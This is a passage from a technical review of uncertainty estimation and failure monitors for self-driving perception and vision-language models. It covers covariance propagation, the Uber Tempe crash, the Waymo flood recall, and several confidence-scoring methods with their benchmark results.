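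Their main question was whether a monitor needs access to a network's internal features. They compared monitors that read these features with monitors that read only information visible from outside the network. That information was the planned path, the command and the car's own motion for VAD, and the predicted lanes for LaneSegNet, which maps nearby lanes. The table gives the AUROC for four kinds of failure.

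| Failure to predict | Internal features | Visible from outside | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapped lanes off by more than 0.5 m | 0.780 | 0.825 | 0.811 |
| Plan over 2 m from the human driver's path | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| Plan touches the road boundary | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |
| Plan passes within 1 m of a road user | 0.705 | 0.703 | not reported |

Adding internal features never gave a statistically clear improvement. A carmaker that buys a sealed perception module may therefore lose little by not having access to them, although only two networks were tested and a more elaborate monitor might extract more. Scores for how unusual VAD's image features were did little or no better than chance at identifying plans that strayed too far or caused a collision, with an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.53.

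The monitors were least accurate on close passes, which matter most for safety. The lane measure covers only predicted lanes that match a real one, so a monitor trained on it gets no training signal about lanes that LaneSegNet misses.

*EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) monitors a whole driving system, Baidu's Apollo, in simulation. It uses messages from the perception, prediction, planning and control modules to estimate the risk of a collision within three seconds. With a threshold meant to flag 5% of safe frames, it warned before all 25 collisions in a highway test and 98 of 99 in a junction test. The median warning came 4.2 seconds before the collision on the highway and 2.8 seconds before it at the junction. A simple time-to-collision rule caught all 99 junction collisions, but only 1.1 seconds ahead.

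Judging by the published precision figures, the monitor also raised a false alarm in 42 of the 50 highway runs without a collision, and in 26 of the 33 at the junction. At 20 frames a second, flagging 5% of safe frames means about one false alarm every second. Most of the first highway warnings also came more than three seconds before the crash, when the researchers still labelled the situation as safe. A stricter threshold cut the false alarms at the junction to 4 of the 33 runs, but the monitor then caught only 64 of the 99 collisions.

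### Shared blind spots

A monitor is least useful when it fails on the same scenes as the system it monitors. Suppose 90% of a detector's misses in a test are due to glare and 10% to dark clothing, and a monitor catches 95% of the glare cases but only 5% of the dark-clothing cases. It catches 86% of the misses overall. On night drives the proportions might be reversed, and the same monitor would then catch 14%.

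A monitor's input can give it the same blind spots as the detector. If the woman in the dark coat is indistinguishable from the verge in the camera image, a monitor that reads the same image may find nothing wrong with it, and one that reads only the detector's output receives no record of her. The monitor in *EvoEye* has this second limitation because its list of obstacles comes from Apollo's own perception module. Running more monitors helps only if they fail on different scenes. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, 2026) combines a function monitor with an anomaly monitor for vehicle perception, but two such monitors could still share a camera's weakness. Radar or lidar would give them a more independent view.

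Training labels can also be a source, because a monitor can't learn from a miss that nobody recorded. Kuhn's labels come partly from safety drivers, who can see what the car overlooked. But if the car misses a pedestrian who stays on the pavement, the driver has no reason to intervene, and the sequence is labelled a success. Daftry and colleagues took their labels from a stereo camera, and strong glare could spoil its images along with those of the camera under test.

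Rabiee and Biswas's Kinect is a better check because it measures depth with its own infrared light. Only a few robots need to carry one, since the others can use the trained monitor without it. But sunlight interferes with the Kinect, so Rabiee and Biswas could collect outdoor training data only when there was little sun, and their monitor had few examples of the conditions in which glare is worst. They recommend lidar as the ideal reference sensor but used the Kinect because it was cheaper.

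Cheng and colleagues search for situations in which a monitor misjudges risk. Their program compares the monitor's risk estimates with what happened in the simulator, generates more runs like those with the largest errors, and retrains the monitor after every 20 runs. With six hours of simulation, this beat random sampling and a search for collisions by up to 13.2 points of F1 score (which combines precision and recall) on dangerous moments that the monitor had previously missed. But the search can vary only what the engineers have made adjustable. Here that was the positions, speeds and timing of other vehicles, so the search could not have produced a pedestrian in front of a low sun.

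## Combining uncertainty across modules

A monitor can flag unreliable perception outputs, but the planner still has to act on the rest, and it often needs a quantity that no single module supplies. For example, to decide whether to brake for a pedestrian, it has to predict where she will be in a few seconds. That prediction combines estimates of her position and speed, so its uncertainty depends on the errors in both.

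### Propagating covariance

Haralick, in *Propagating Covariance in Computer Vision*, worked out how small errors in an algorithm's input become errors in its output. He describes the errors with a covariance matrix. Its diagonal holds the variance of each quantity, and the other entries show how far the errors of each pair of quantities rise and fall together. If the input *X* has covariance Σ<sub>*X*</sub> and the algorithm computes Θ = *h*(*X*), the output has a covariance of about

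Σ<sub>Θ</sub> = *J* Σ<sub>*X*</sub> *J*<sup>T</sup>

where *J* is the matrix of derivatives of *h*, which gives the change in each output for a slight change in each input. Förstner's formula for the depth error of a pair of cameras is the case with one input and one output.

Many vision algorithms have no explicit formula for their output. They search for the Θ that minimises some function *F*(*X*, Θ), such as the total squared distance between a curve and a set of points. At a minimum, the gradient *g* = ∂*F*/∂Θ is zero. This is true for the ideal input and for the noisy one, so to a first approximation the effects of the two changes cancel:

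(∂*g*/∂*X*) Δ*X* + (∂*g*/∂Θ) ΔΘ = 0

Solving for ΔΘ gives *J* = −(∂*g*/∂Θ)<sup>−1</sup> (∂*g*/∂*X*), and the covariance formula applies as before. The algorithm can calculate this covariance with every result.

The method assumes that the errors add to the true values, average zero and are small enough that the function is nearly linear over their range. With the cameras from Förstner's example, an object 40 metres away shifts by 7.5 pixels between the two images. If that shift is wrong by 2 pixels, the formula gives a depth error of 10.7 metres in either direction. The real error is 14.5 metres if the object appears too far away and 8.4 metres if too near. Haralick recommends checking the predicted covariance by repeatedly adding random noise to known inputs and measuring the spread of the results, which can also expose software bugs. He accepts that the method does not cover errors of structure,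 which are common in the later stages of vision. A missed pedestrian is one such error, because it can't be described as a small error in her position.

### Calibrated modules in a miscalibrated system

If a pedestrian is at position *p* and moves at speed *v*, she will be at *p* + *Hv* after *H* seconds. Here *J* is (1, *H*), and the formula gives the variance of the prediction as

σ<sub>*H*</sub>² = σ<sub>*p*</sub>² + *H*²σ<sub>*v*</sub>² + 2*H*ρσ<sub>*p*</sub>σ<sub>*v*</sub>

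The correlation ρ between the errors in a person's estimated position and speed lies between −1 and 1. When ρ is positive, a system that places the person too far along their path also tends to overestimate their speed. This can happen if a tracker calculates speed from successive positions, because an error in the latest position then affects both estimates.

A planner can calculate the first two terms from the uncertainty that each module reports, but not the third. In *Marginal Calibration Does Not Compose*, Baral (2026) calculated the effect of omitting it for a planner that looks 3 seconds ahead, with standard deviations of 0.30 metres for the position error and 0.20 metres a second for the speed error. Without the third term, the predicted position has a standard deviation of 0.67 metres, and its 95% interval extends 1.31 metres either way. If ρ is +0.9, the real standard deviation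 is 0.88 metres and the interval contains the true position only 86.5% of the time. If ρ is −0.9, the real standard deviation is 0.35 metres and the interval contains the true position 99.98% of the time. Both modules are perfectly calibrated in each case, so testing them separately would not reveal the problem.

Baral also gives a short proof that no rule for calculating the prediction's uncertainty from the two modules' separate uncertainties can fix this. Those uncertainties are the same whether ρ is +0.9 or −0.9, so any such rule gives the same answer in both cases. The correct answers differ, so the rule is wrong in at least one of them. The proof does not assume normally distributed errors, and calibrating each module more carefully would not help. Haralick's early hope of deducing the performance of the whole system from that of its parts therefore fails here.

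Engineers have long known about the third term. Kalman filters, a standard tracking tool, estimate position and speed together and keep the covariance between them. Baral's result concerns modules that separate teams or suppliers develop and test, and that pass on only their own variances.

### Three remedies

The most direct remedy is to measure the joint covariance. Engineers log both modules' outputs at the same moments, compare them with the truth to find the errors, and estimate ρ along with the variances. In Baral's simulations, 250 such samples brought coverage within two percentage points of 95% in over 92% of trials, and 1,000 samples did so in nearly all of them.

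Without joint data, a planner can assume that ρ is 1, which gives the prediction its largest possible standard deviation, σ<sub>*p*</sub> + *H*σ<sub>*v*</sub>, or 0.90 metres in the example. If engineers can establish that ρ is no higher than 0.5, this maximum falls to 0.79 metres.

The third option is to calibrate only the output that the planner uses, such as the predicted position or the collision risk. Conformal prediction is one way to do this. This approach accounts for whatever dependence between modules was present in the calibration data, but engineers have to repeat the calibration after changing any module and recheck it when driving conditions change.

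Baral tested the first two remedies on a simulated robot that crosses the path of a moving obstacle. Every 0.2 seconds, the robot predicts the risk of a collision and stops if the risk is 5% or more. Each row of the table gives the results of 30,000 runs.

| Correlation | Covariance used by the planner | Coverage | Collisions per 10,000 runs | Average steps stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.9 | Errors assumed unrelated | 86.46% | 39.7 | 12.40 |
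| +0.9 | True | 95.00% | 8.7 | 14.92 |
| +0.9 | Estimated from 1,000 samples | 95.25% | 7.7 | 15.38 |
| +0.9 | Worst case | 95.50% | 7.3 | 15.16 |
| −0.9 | Errors assumed unrelated | 99.98% | 1.7 | 10.89 |
| −0.9 | True | 94.98% | 164.0 | 6.74 |
| −0.9 | Estimated from 1,000 samples | 95.18% | 160.3 | 6.74 |
| −0.9 | Worst case | 100.00% | 0.0 | 14.33 |

With positive correlation, ignoring the dependence made collisions more than four times as common. When the correlation was negative, the correct covariance led to almost a hundred times as many collisions as the wrong one. Baral attributes the lower figure to excessive caution, which is correct but incomplete. The planner could proceed at any risk below 5%, and accurate predictions let it do so more often. The overly wide intervals had provided an unintended safety margin. An engineer who corrects the covariance should therefore also reconsider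 the risk threshold, and compare the designs at equal stopping times.

Baral presents the study as a demonstration of the mechanism, not an estimate of how large the effect is in real systems. The study models two modules with normally distributed errors and a robot that never fails to detect the obstacle. It also redraws the errors at every step, so a robot that misjudges the obstacle judges it again independently 0.2 seconds later, whereas real errors often persist for many frames. In a neural pipeline, the correlation may also change with the scene, for example between day and night, in which case a single value of ρ measured over a whole test drive would be wrong for both.

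### Covariance intersection

Dependence also matters when two modules estimate the same quantity. If a camera and a radar each give a pedestrian's position, with covariances *A* and *B*, and their errors are uncorrelated, the best combination has a covariance *P* that satisfies *P*<sup>−1</sup> = *A*<sup>−1</sup> + *B*<sup>−1</sup>. Combining two equally uncertain estimates this way halves the variance. If the fusion module receives the same camera estimate twice, once directly and once through the tracker, the formula still halves the variance, although the second copy adds no information. If the estimate keeps circulating, the calculated variance keeps shrinking even though the error does not.

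Covariance intersection, which Julier and Uhlmann proposed in 1997, avoids this without knowing the correlation. It takes a weighted average of the two inverse covariances instead of their sum:

*P*<sup>−1</sup> = ω*A*<sup>−1</sup> + (1 − ω)*B*<sup>−1</sup>

The combined estimate is *P*(ω*A*<sup>−1</sup>*a* + (1 − ω)*B*<sup>−1</sup>*b*), where *a* and *b* are the two original estimates. The weight ω lies between 0 and 1, and the program usually picks the value that makes *P* smallest. If neither *A* nor *B* understates its own module's error, *P* does not understate the combined error, however the two errors are correlated. An estimate combined with itself keeps the same variance, as it should.

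For a single number, such as distance, the method just selects the more certain estimate. It is more useful when each sensor is precise in a different direction. Suppose the camera's estimate of a pedestrian's position has a standard deviation of 0.2 metres sideways and 2 metres in depth, and the radar's has the reverse. With ω at one half, the combined standard deviation is 0.28 metres in both directions. If the errors were unrelated, the ordinary formula would correctly give 0.20 metres, so the method loses some precision by guarding against correlated errors.

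Covariance intersection combines two estimates of the same quantity, such as a pedestrian's position as measured by two sensors. Baral points out that predicting the pedestrian's path is a different problem, because the planner adds two different quantities. Covariance intersection also requires both sensors to have detected the pedestrian.

### Several looks at the same hazard

Detection errors can also be correlated, so that a system misses the same hazard in image after image. The detection rate for single images does not show how often this happens, just as separate variances do not determine the uncertainty of a prediction.

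In *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026) model the perception of a robot that has to recognise areas to avoid, such as the floor around a wet-floor sign. Their function *m* gives the probability that a new observation reveals an unsafe area at a given position relative to the robot. To allow for repeated misses, they reserve part of the total permitted risk δ, called γ, for surroundings in which the system may never recognise the hazard. For all other surroundings, they choose a cautiously low *m*.

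The guarantee is based on a danger score *c*/(*r* + ℓ), where *r* is the distance to the nearest undetected unsafe area and *c* and ℓ are positive constants. The score reaches *c*/ℓ when the robot enters the area. The robot has to gather enough observations to keep the expected score at or below (δ − γ)*c*/ℓ. By Ville's inequality, a score that is never negative and does not rise on average then has a probability of at most δ − γ of ever reaching *c*/ℓ. Adding γ for the hopeless surroundings gives a total risk of at most δ over the whole journey.

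The robot moves at up to 0.35 metres a second and needs about 3 seconds per observation, so the researchers allow for three observations over the last 4 metres, each with about a 75% chance of revealing the hazard. They obtain a guarantee that 90% of journeys will be safe. In simulation, the robot avoided the hazard in 28 of 30 runs (93%). This only weakly supports the guarantee, because a robot that was safe 85% of the time would do at least as well in about one such test in seven. The real robot avoided the hazard in 13 of 15 runs.

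The 90% also rests on less cautious assumptions than the method allows. The main text assigns a third of the risk to γ, but the calculation in the appendix sets γ to zero, which the researchers acknowledge is not conservative. Under their cautious alternative, the guarantee drops to 75% if the 25% of missed detections all occur in surroundings where the system never sees the hazard. The function *m* also hardly varies with position in the calculation. The robot discards measurements from within 3 metres because nearby obstacles block its view, so the later observations may add less than calculated.

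### When uncertainty helps the planner

Even a correct uncertainty estimate is useful only if later modules respond to it sensibly. Deglurkar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline*, propose working backwards from a requirement on the whole system, such as a limit α on the probability of a bad outcome. They split this probability by the type of scene *z* and by *l*, which describes how a module's stated uncertainty relates to its error:

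Σ<sub>*z*</sub> Σ<sub>*l*</sub> P(bad outcome | *l*, *z*) P(*l* | *z*) P(*z*) < α

The first factor measures how well the later modules handle poor inputs, and the second describes the module under study. For example, suppose a tracker fails in 2% of cases when the detector's scores are well calibrated and in 40% when they are not, and the requirement is that it fail in at most 10% of cases overall. The system meets this requirement only if the scores are badly calibrated in at most 21% of cases. If a better tracker fails in only 9% of the badly calibrated cases, the system meets the requirement however often they occur.

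In one system that warns pilots about vehicles on the runway, a detector gives each possible vehicle a confidence score, and a tracker combines the scores over time into a probability that the vehicle exists. Researchers compared three trackers using data from 12 landings and found that poor calibration of the detector harmed the simplest one most. That tracker treats every score *s* as independent evidence, with odds of *s*/(1 − *s*). Three scores of 0.8 then multiply to odds of 64 to 1, or a probability of 98%, even if the same smudge on the runway produced all three. The other two trackers use the average and the variance of recent scores.

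A tracker that ignored the scores and only counted how often the detector reported something missed 21.7% of vehicles and produced 4.8 false alarms per 100 real vehicles. The best of the three trackers that used the scores missed 20.4% but produced 7.9 false alarms per 100. The tracker that ignored the scores also kept its miss and false-alarm rates within set limits over a wider range of image brightness than any of the others. The scores apparently did little to help correct detector errors caused by changes in brightness.

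The second case study used 12,452 examples from real drives in Boston and Singapore. A network predicted the path of the nearest road user, and a planner chose the car's own path. The researchers tested two measures of the network's uncertainty, which were the spread around its most likely path and its uncertainty about which of several paths the road user would take. They also tested two responses to high uncertainty, which were keeping further away from the other road user and staying closer to the centre of the lane. The table gives two average costs, in hundredths, relative to a planner that knew the other road user's real future path. Lower values are better.

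| Uncertainty measure | Reaction | Overall driving cost | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1.44 | 0.46 |
| Spread | Keep away | −0.76 | 0.38 |
| Spread | Stay in lane | −0.49 | 7.77 |
| Indecision | Keep away | 2.90 | −2.63 |
| Indecision | Stay in lane | −0.19 | 8.28 |

Keeping away improved overall driving with one uncertainty measure and worsened it with the other. Staying in the lane improved overall driving with both measures but brought the car closer to other road users. The safety cost is the negative of the smallest distance to another road user, so if distances are in metres, the best design increased that distance by only about 3 centimetres compared with ignoring uncertainty. Averaging over so many scenes could hide larger gains in the few where a collision was likely.

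The lane-keeping planner also shows how a formula can misuse uncertainty. It multiplies the cost of a collision by the uncertainty σ, which runs from 0 to 1, and the cost of leaving the lane by 1/(1 − σ). Relative to lane-keeping, collisions therefore have a weight proportional to σ(1 − σ), which is highest at σ = 0.5. At σ = 0, the collision cost has no weight, even if the network is completely certain that someone will step in front of the car. The researchers found that the planner worked best at an uncertainty of about 0.5 and that results depended heavily on the choice of formula.

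The analysis treats each plan as a single decision, but in a moving car, each decision changes what the camera sees next. Braking early, for example, can reduce the uncertainty that prompted it.

### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, described in its report how one module's changing output disrupted the next. The car's perception system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph, and tracked her until the crash, but it never classified her as a pedestrian.

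| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
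| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and from a typical goal for its class. Whenever the class changed, it discarded the previous positions. The woman was walking steadily across the road, but the prediction module kept treating her as a new object with no history. Keeping the history might not have been enough, because when she was briefly classified consistently as a vehicle or bicycle, the software predicted that she would follow her lane and pass beside the car. The design did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

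The system detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began, and it was not designed to brake hard merely to soften a collision. A rough calculation that ignores processing delays suggests that the car could have stopped within the system's own braking limits if it had begun braking about 2.2 seconds before impact, but at that point the software still predicted that a bicycle would stay in the next lane.

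The sensors were recording the pedestrian's position throughout, so a prediction module that received "vehicle or bicycle, moving left to right" could have used the movement to predict her path without knowing which class was correct. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history after reclassification. Fortune (2019) reported that, according to Uber, the revised system would have identified her and begun braking more than 4 seconds before impact.

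The NTSB gives the probable cause of the crash as the operator's failure to watch the road, because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It lists Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors, and does not describe the crash as a failure of uncertainty estimation. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement.

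### Slowing for flood water

In Tempe, the prediction module lost information from the sensors, but in a case from April 2026, information about the hazard seems to have reached the planner. An empty Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable and "proceeded at reduced speed". The flood swept the car away (FOX 7 Austin, *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters*). Waymo recalled the software in all 3,791 of its driverless vehicles because they might slow down for such water on higher-speed roads but not stop.

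The filing leaves the cause blank. The car may have assigned a low probability to the water being impassable, or the planner may have had a poor rule for acting on a high probability. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a later filing on Waymo cars that entered motorway construction zones, lists two possible causes: giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards and failing to recognise the construction zone.

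Slowing down is often a sensible response to uncertainty, as it is for the pedestrian at dusk. For flood water, it helps only if it gives the car a chance to judge the depth before reaching the water, and if the car stops when it still can't tell. Driving slowly into deep water is a compromise between stopping and driving on at normal speed, but it can end as badly as driving on.

A planner that always stopped when in doubt would also stop for many harmless puddles. FOX 7 Austin reported that a Waymo car blocked traffic in Austin in early May 2026, apparently because of water on the road. Witnesses said human drivers in the next lane got through without trouble.

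On the day of the flood, Waymo changed its maps and weather rules to keep its cars away from places and times with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. This first remedy did not depend on the cars assessing the water correctly. Waymo was still developing a final remedy when it filed the recall report in May.

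## Uncertainty in vision-language and end-to-end models

Investigators could reconstruct the Tempe crash second by second because the car's modules had recorded a class and a predicted path for the woman it hit. An end-to-end driving network turns camera images directly into a planned path or a steering command, without necessarily classifying other road users or predicting their paths. If it steers towards a pedestrian, the log may contain only the images and the steering angle. An engineer can't tell from those whether the network failed to detect the pedestrian or detected her and steered badly, and a monitor has no bounding box to compare with the radar data.

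Vision-language models raise the same problem in text. They take an image and a question and write an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If a driver asks whether the road ahead is clear, the model may answer "yes". That answer contains no score for the woman in the dark coat, but engineers can try to estimate confidence in the whole answer. They can read the probabilities of its tokens, ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, compare several answers to the same question, or train a small classifier, called a probe, on the network's internal features.

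### Token probabilities

The simplest confidence score is the product of the probabilities the network gave to the tokens in its answer. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 give a score of 0.65. Long answers score low just because they have more tokens, so engineers often use a per-token average instead, which here is 0.87.

Either figure takes almost no computation, but it measures how predictable the wording is, and predictable wording can be wrong. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an extreme case. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, had an average token confidence of 0.999 on 2,000 questions about everyday photographs but answered 55.6% of them correctly. The paper suggests that the model's very short answers may partly explain this gap.

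Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which makes them more accurate on hard questions but can make their token probabilities a less reliable measure of confidence. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) compares Qwen3-VL-8B answering directly, the same model prompted to reason, and a version trained to reason. Its main measure, the prediction rejection ratio, is 1 if a confidence score ranks every right answer above every wrong one and 0 if the ranking is no better than random. The table gives this ratio for questions on mathematical figures (MathVista) and for naming the breed of a cat or dog.

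| Task | Confidence from | Direct answer | Prompted to reason | Trained to reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Token probabilities | 0.432 | 0.219 | 0.011 |
| Mathematics | "Is this answer correct?" | 0.473 | 0.557 | 0.291 |
| Mathematics | Agreement of ten answers | 0.345 | 0.684 | 0.767 |
| Pet breeds | Token probabilities | 0.710 | 0.231 | 0.120 |
| Pet breeds | "Is this answer correct?" | 0.709 | 0.314 | 0.538 |
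| Pet breeds | Agreement of ten answers | 0.525 | 0.264 | 0.223 |

Accuracy in mathematics rose from 63.6% to 80.3% across the three versions, but the token probabilities became useless for finding the remaining errors. Welch and colleagues think this happens because the reasoning has usually determined the answer before the network writes it. The final tokens are then easy to predict, whether or not the reasoning was sound.

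They tested this on 3,900 general-knowledge questions about images by hiding every mention of the answer in the reasoning and recalculating the token probabilities. The ratio rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 for direct answers. Hiding the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210.

### Stated percentages

Anyone can ask a model how sure it is, even if its maker doesn't reveal token probabilities. The reply may carry little information. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, gave Qwen2-VL-2B 100 photographs of food with four possible labels each, then repeated the test with the photographs blurred, darkened or otherwise damaged. The model's average stated confidence stayed between 87% and 90% in all 19 conditions. Under the strongest glare, where it made 13 errors, token probabilities separated right answers from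 wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.91, against 0.69 for the stated figure. (Some of the study's more striking comparisons rest on a single error.)

When Ferdous cut image brightness to 15% and added noise, accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, slightly below chance, but average token confidence fell by only 0.057 and stated confidence by only 0.029. He recommends checking the brightness of the image before it reaches the model. This kind of simple monitor would also help at dusk.

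Training can make stated percentages much better calibrated. *VL-Calibration* (2026) trains a model to describe the image, reason about it, and give separate confidences for the two. The overall confidence is their harmonic mean,

2*c*<sub>vis</sub>*c*<sub>reas</sub> / (*c*<sub>vis</sub> + *c*<sub>reas</sub>)

so 0.9 for seeing and 0.3 for reasoning give 0.45. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, tested this method with Qwen3-VL-8B on ten sets of questions, mostly mathematical. The training reduced the average ECE from 0.402 to 0.081 and raised the AUROC from 0.561 to 0.768.

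They then tested whether the confidence depended on what the model had written. Inserting a single error into the description, the reasoning or the answer lowered the trained model's confidence by 0.065 on average, a slightly smaller drop than before the training. Blocking its access to everything it had written raised its confidence by 0.018. Remarks such as "let me recheck" did not consistently lower its confidence.

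The trained score is still useful for separating right answers from wrong ones. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model could achieve a low ECE by learning how often it succeeds on questions of a given difficulty. A planner could use such a score to recognize that dusk scenes are hard, but not that this description omits a pedestrian.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that the quality of stated confidence varied widely among newer commercial models, even within one company's range. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had a Brier score of 0.103, while the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had 0.367, the worst in the study. The benchmark is a general test of language models, so its results may not carry over to questions about images.

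### Agreement and trained probes

Agreement among repeated answers can be measured without access to the network's internals. An engineer runs the same question ten times with some randomness and takes the share of answers that match the most common one. In Welch and colleagues' mathematics test, agreement became more informative when the model reasoned, perhaps because faulty reasoning goes wrong in different ways on different runs. On pet breeds it lost more than half its value, although they call it robust. Spotting a pedestrian is closer to recognising a breed than to solving a geometry problem, so the weaker result may be more relevant to a car.

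Ten answers can also share a mistake, as the members of an ensemble can. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) reports a small text-only test in which three further answers all supported the original one for four of one model's nine wrong answers and two of another's eight. Running a model ten times also takes more computation, which a moving car may not have time for.

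A probe needs only one run of the network to estimate whether an answer is right. It is a small classifier trained on the network's internal features, using answers known to be right or wrong. On MathVision, another set of mathematical questions with images, the probe in *You Only Think Once* (2026) reached an AUROC of 0.72, 0.82 and 0.86 for models with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion parameters. In *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (2026), a probe reached 0.96 in the most favourable test, against 0.78 for agreement among ten answers. Measures of where the network's attention fell in the image did no better than chance.

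These probes require access to the network's internals, and they learn from particular kinds of question. *VLM-UQBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how unevenly a probe can perform. It uses questions that blind people asked about their own photographs, sorted by the source of the difficulty: a poor photograph, an unclear question, or a mismatch between the two, such as a question about "the bottle" when the photograph shows several. The table gives the AUROC for telling each kind from clear cases. Semantic entropy measures agreement by grouping ten answers by meaning and calculating the entropy of the groups.

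| Model | Method | Poor photograph | Unclear question | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Token probabilities | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Semantic entropy | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | BICR, a trained probe | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Semantic entropy | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.75 |

The probe from *Grounded or Guessing?* (2026) was the best at detecting poor photographs but nearly useless for detecting mismatches. Gemini does not provide token probabilities, so the researchers could only compare its sampled answers.

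Refusals explain some of this success. Gemini 3.1 Pro declined to answer 46% of the questions about poor photographs and only 2% of those about clear ones. The length of its answer identified poor photographs with an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.67 for semantic entropy. Controlling for length reduced the best agreement score's AUROC to 0.51. A refusal is a good warning, but in these cases the uncertainty score added almost nothing to it.

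The benchmark tests whether a score can detect difficult inputs, which is easier than detecting wrong answers. In a separate experiment with computer-generated scenes, Wang and colleagues altered images and questions until some correct answers became wrong. The rise in uncertainty identified those cases with a median AUROC of only 0.60.

### Uncertainty about seeing and deciding

All four methods give one confidence value for the whole answer. A low value doesn't show whether it would help more for the car to look again or to reject the plan. *Know Where You're Uncertain When Planning with Multimodal Foundation Models* (Bhatt, Yang and colleagues, 2024; presented at MLSys 2025) separates the two cases. It calculates one score for the image encoder of LLaVA-1.5-7B and another for the text generator that follows it. The paper calls both "uncertainty scores", although a higher value means more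 certainty.

For perception, they attached a classifier to the image encoder and used conformal prediction to calibrate it on about 3,000 objects in 542 simulated driving images. For each new object, they find the threshold at which the prediction set contains only the top class. The score is the share of calibration objects whose true class passes that threshold.

They present this as a lower bound on the probability that the object's label is right. But conformal prediction guarantees only average coverage at a threshold fixed beforehand, and this threshold depends on the object. Suppose the classifier gives 0.50 to "pedestrian" and 0.49 to "signpost". If most calibration objects were easy, 90% of them might pass the resulting threshold, and the object would score 0.90 even though its label has only about a 50% chance of being right.

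For decisions, the model writes a plan, and the researchers ask it whether the plan obeys ten traffic rules, such as waiting for pedestrians. They calibrate the model's probability of answering "yes" on 400 simulated images. A program supplies the correct answers by converting each plan into a sequence of states and checking it against the rules, so nobody has to label the plans by hand. The program also uses a list of the objects in the image. If that list omits the woman in the dark coat, the program wrongly marks a plan to drive on as obeying the pedestrian rule.

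When the perception score is below 0.7, the robot takes another image, for instance after turning the camera. To improve the model's decisions, the researchers fine-tuned it on plans that had passed the check, using only images with high perception scores. They tested the result on 50 real driving scenes.

| Version, with repeated looks | Average probability that the plan obeys the rules |
|---|---|
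| Original model | 0.316 |
| Fine-tuned without the perception filter | 0.933 |
| Fine-tuned with the perception filter | 0.959 |

Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning on checked plans, and separating the two kinds of uncertainty added 2.6 percentage points. Four of the 50 final plans broke a rule, and all four had decision scores below 0.7, so rejecting plans below that threshold cut violations from 8% to zero. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since at most 46 plans were left, and a true violation rate of 6% would produce no violations in 46 plans about 6% of the time. A threshold that also rejected most of the good plans would have cut violations to zero too.

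### Common objects in unusual settings

Uncertainty scores matter most where a model makes unexpected errors. For vision-language models, it is hard to define such cases as inputs unlike the training data, because that data covers much of the internet and companies seldom publish it. In *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) therefore look for common objects that are incidental to the scene or have an unusual form.

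The benchmark uses images from two general collections and two driving datasets. It tests objects whose correct labels got low scores from CLIP or BLIP-2, models that score how well a text matches an image. Objects with a low score from only one model form the simple set, and those with low scores from both form the hard set. People then checked samples. The benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no questions, which ask both whether an image contains an object and whether it does not, so that a model can't score well by always answering "yes".

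| Model | Ordinary cases | Simple set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.95% | 73.37% | 65.13% |
| Gemini | 91.12% | 71.78% | 63.54% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.35% | 64.65% | 68.70% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 91.66% | 72.37% | 58.49% |

Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Gemini's accuracy on the hard set to 73.45% but lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on ordinary cases to 78.13%. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. All ten models tested are at least a generation old, and newer ones may do better.

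Lin and colleagues argue on statistical grounds that these objects lie outside the models' training data. A simpler explanation is that the objects are difficult. The researchers chose them because two other models matched them poorly, so the selection itself accounts for some of the drop in accuracy. For a driver the distinction hardly matters, since a pedestrian at the edge of a busy street is both common and easy to overlook. OODBench measures accuracy, not confidence, so it doesn't show whether any of the four methods would flag these errors.

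### Between a model and its tools

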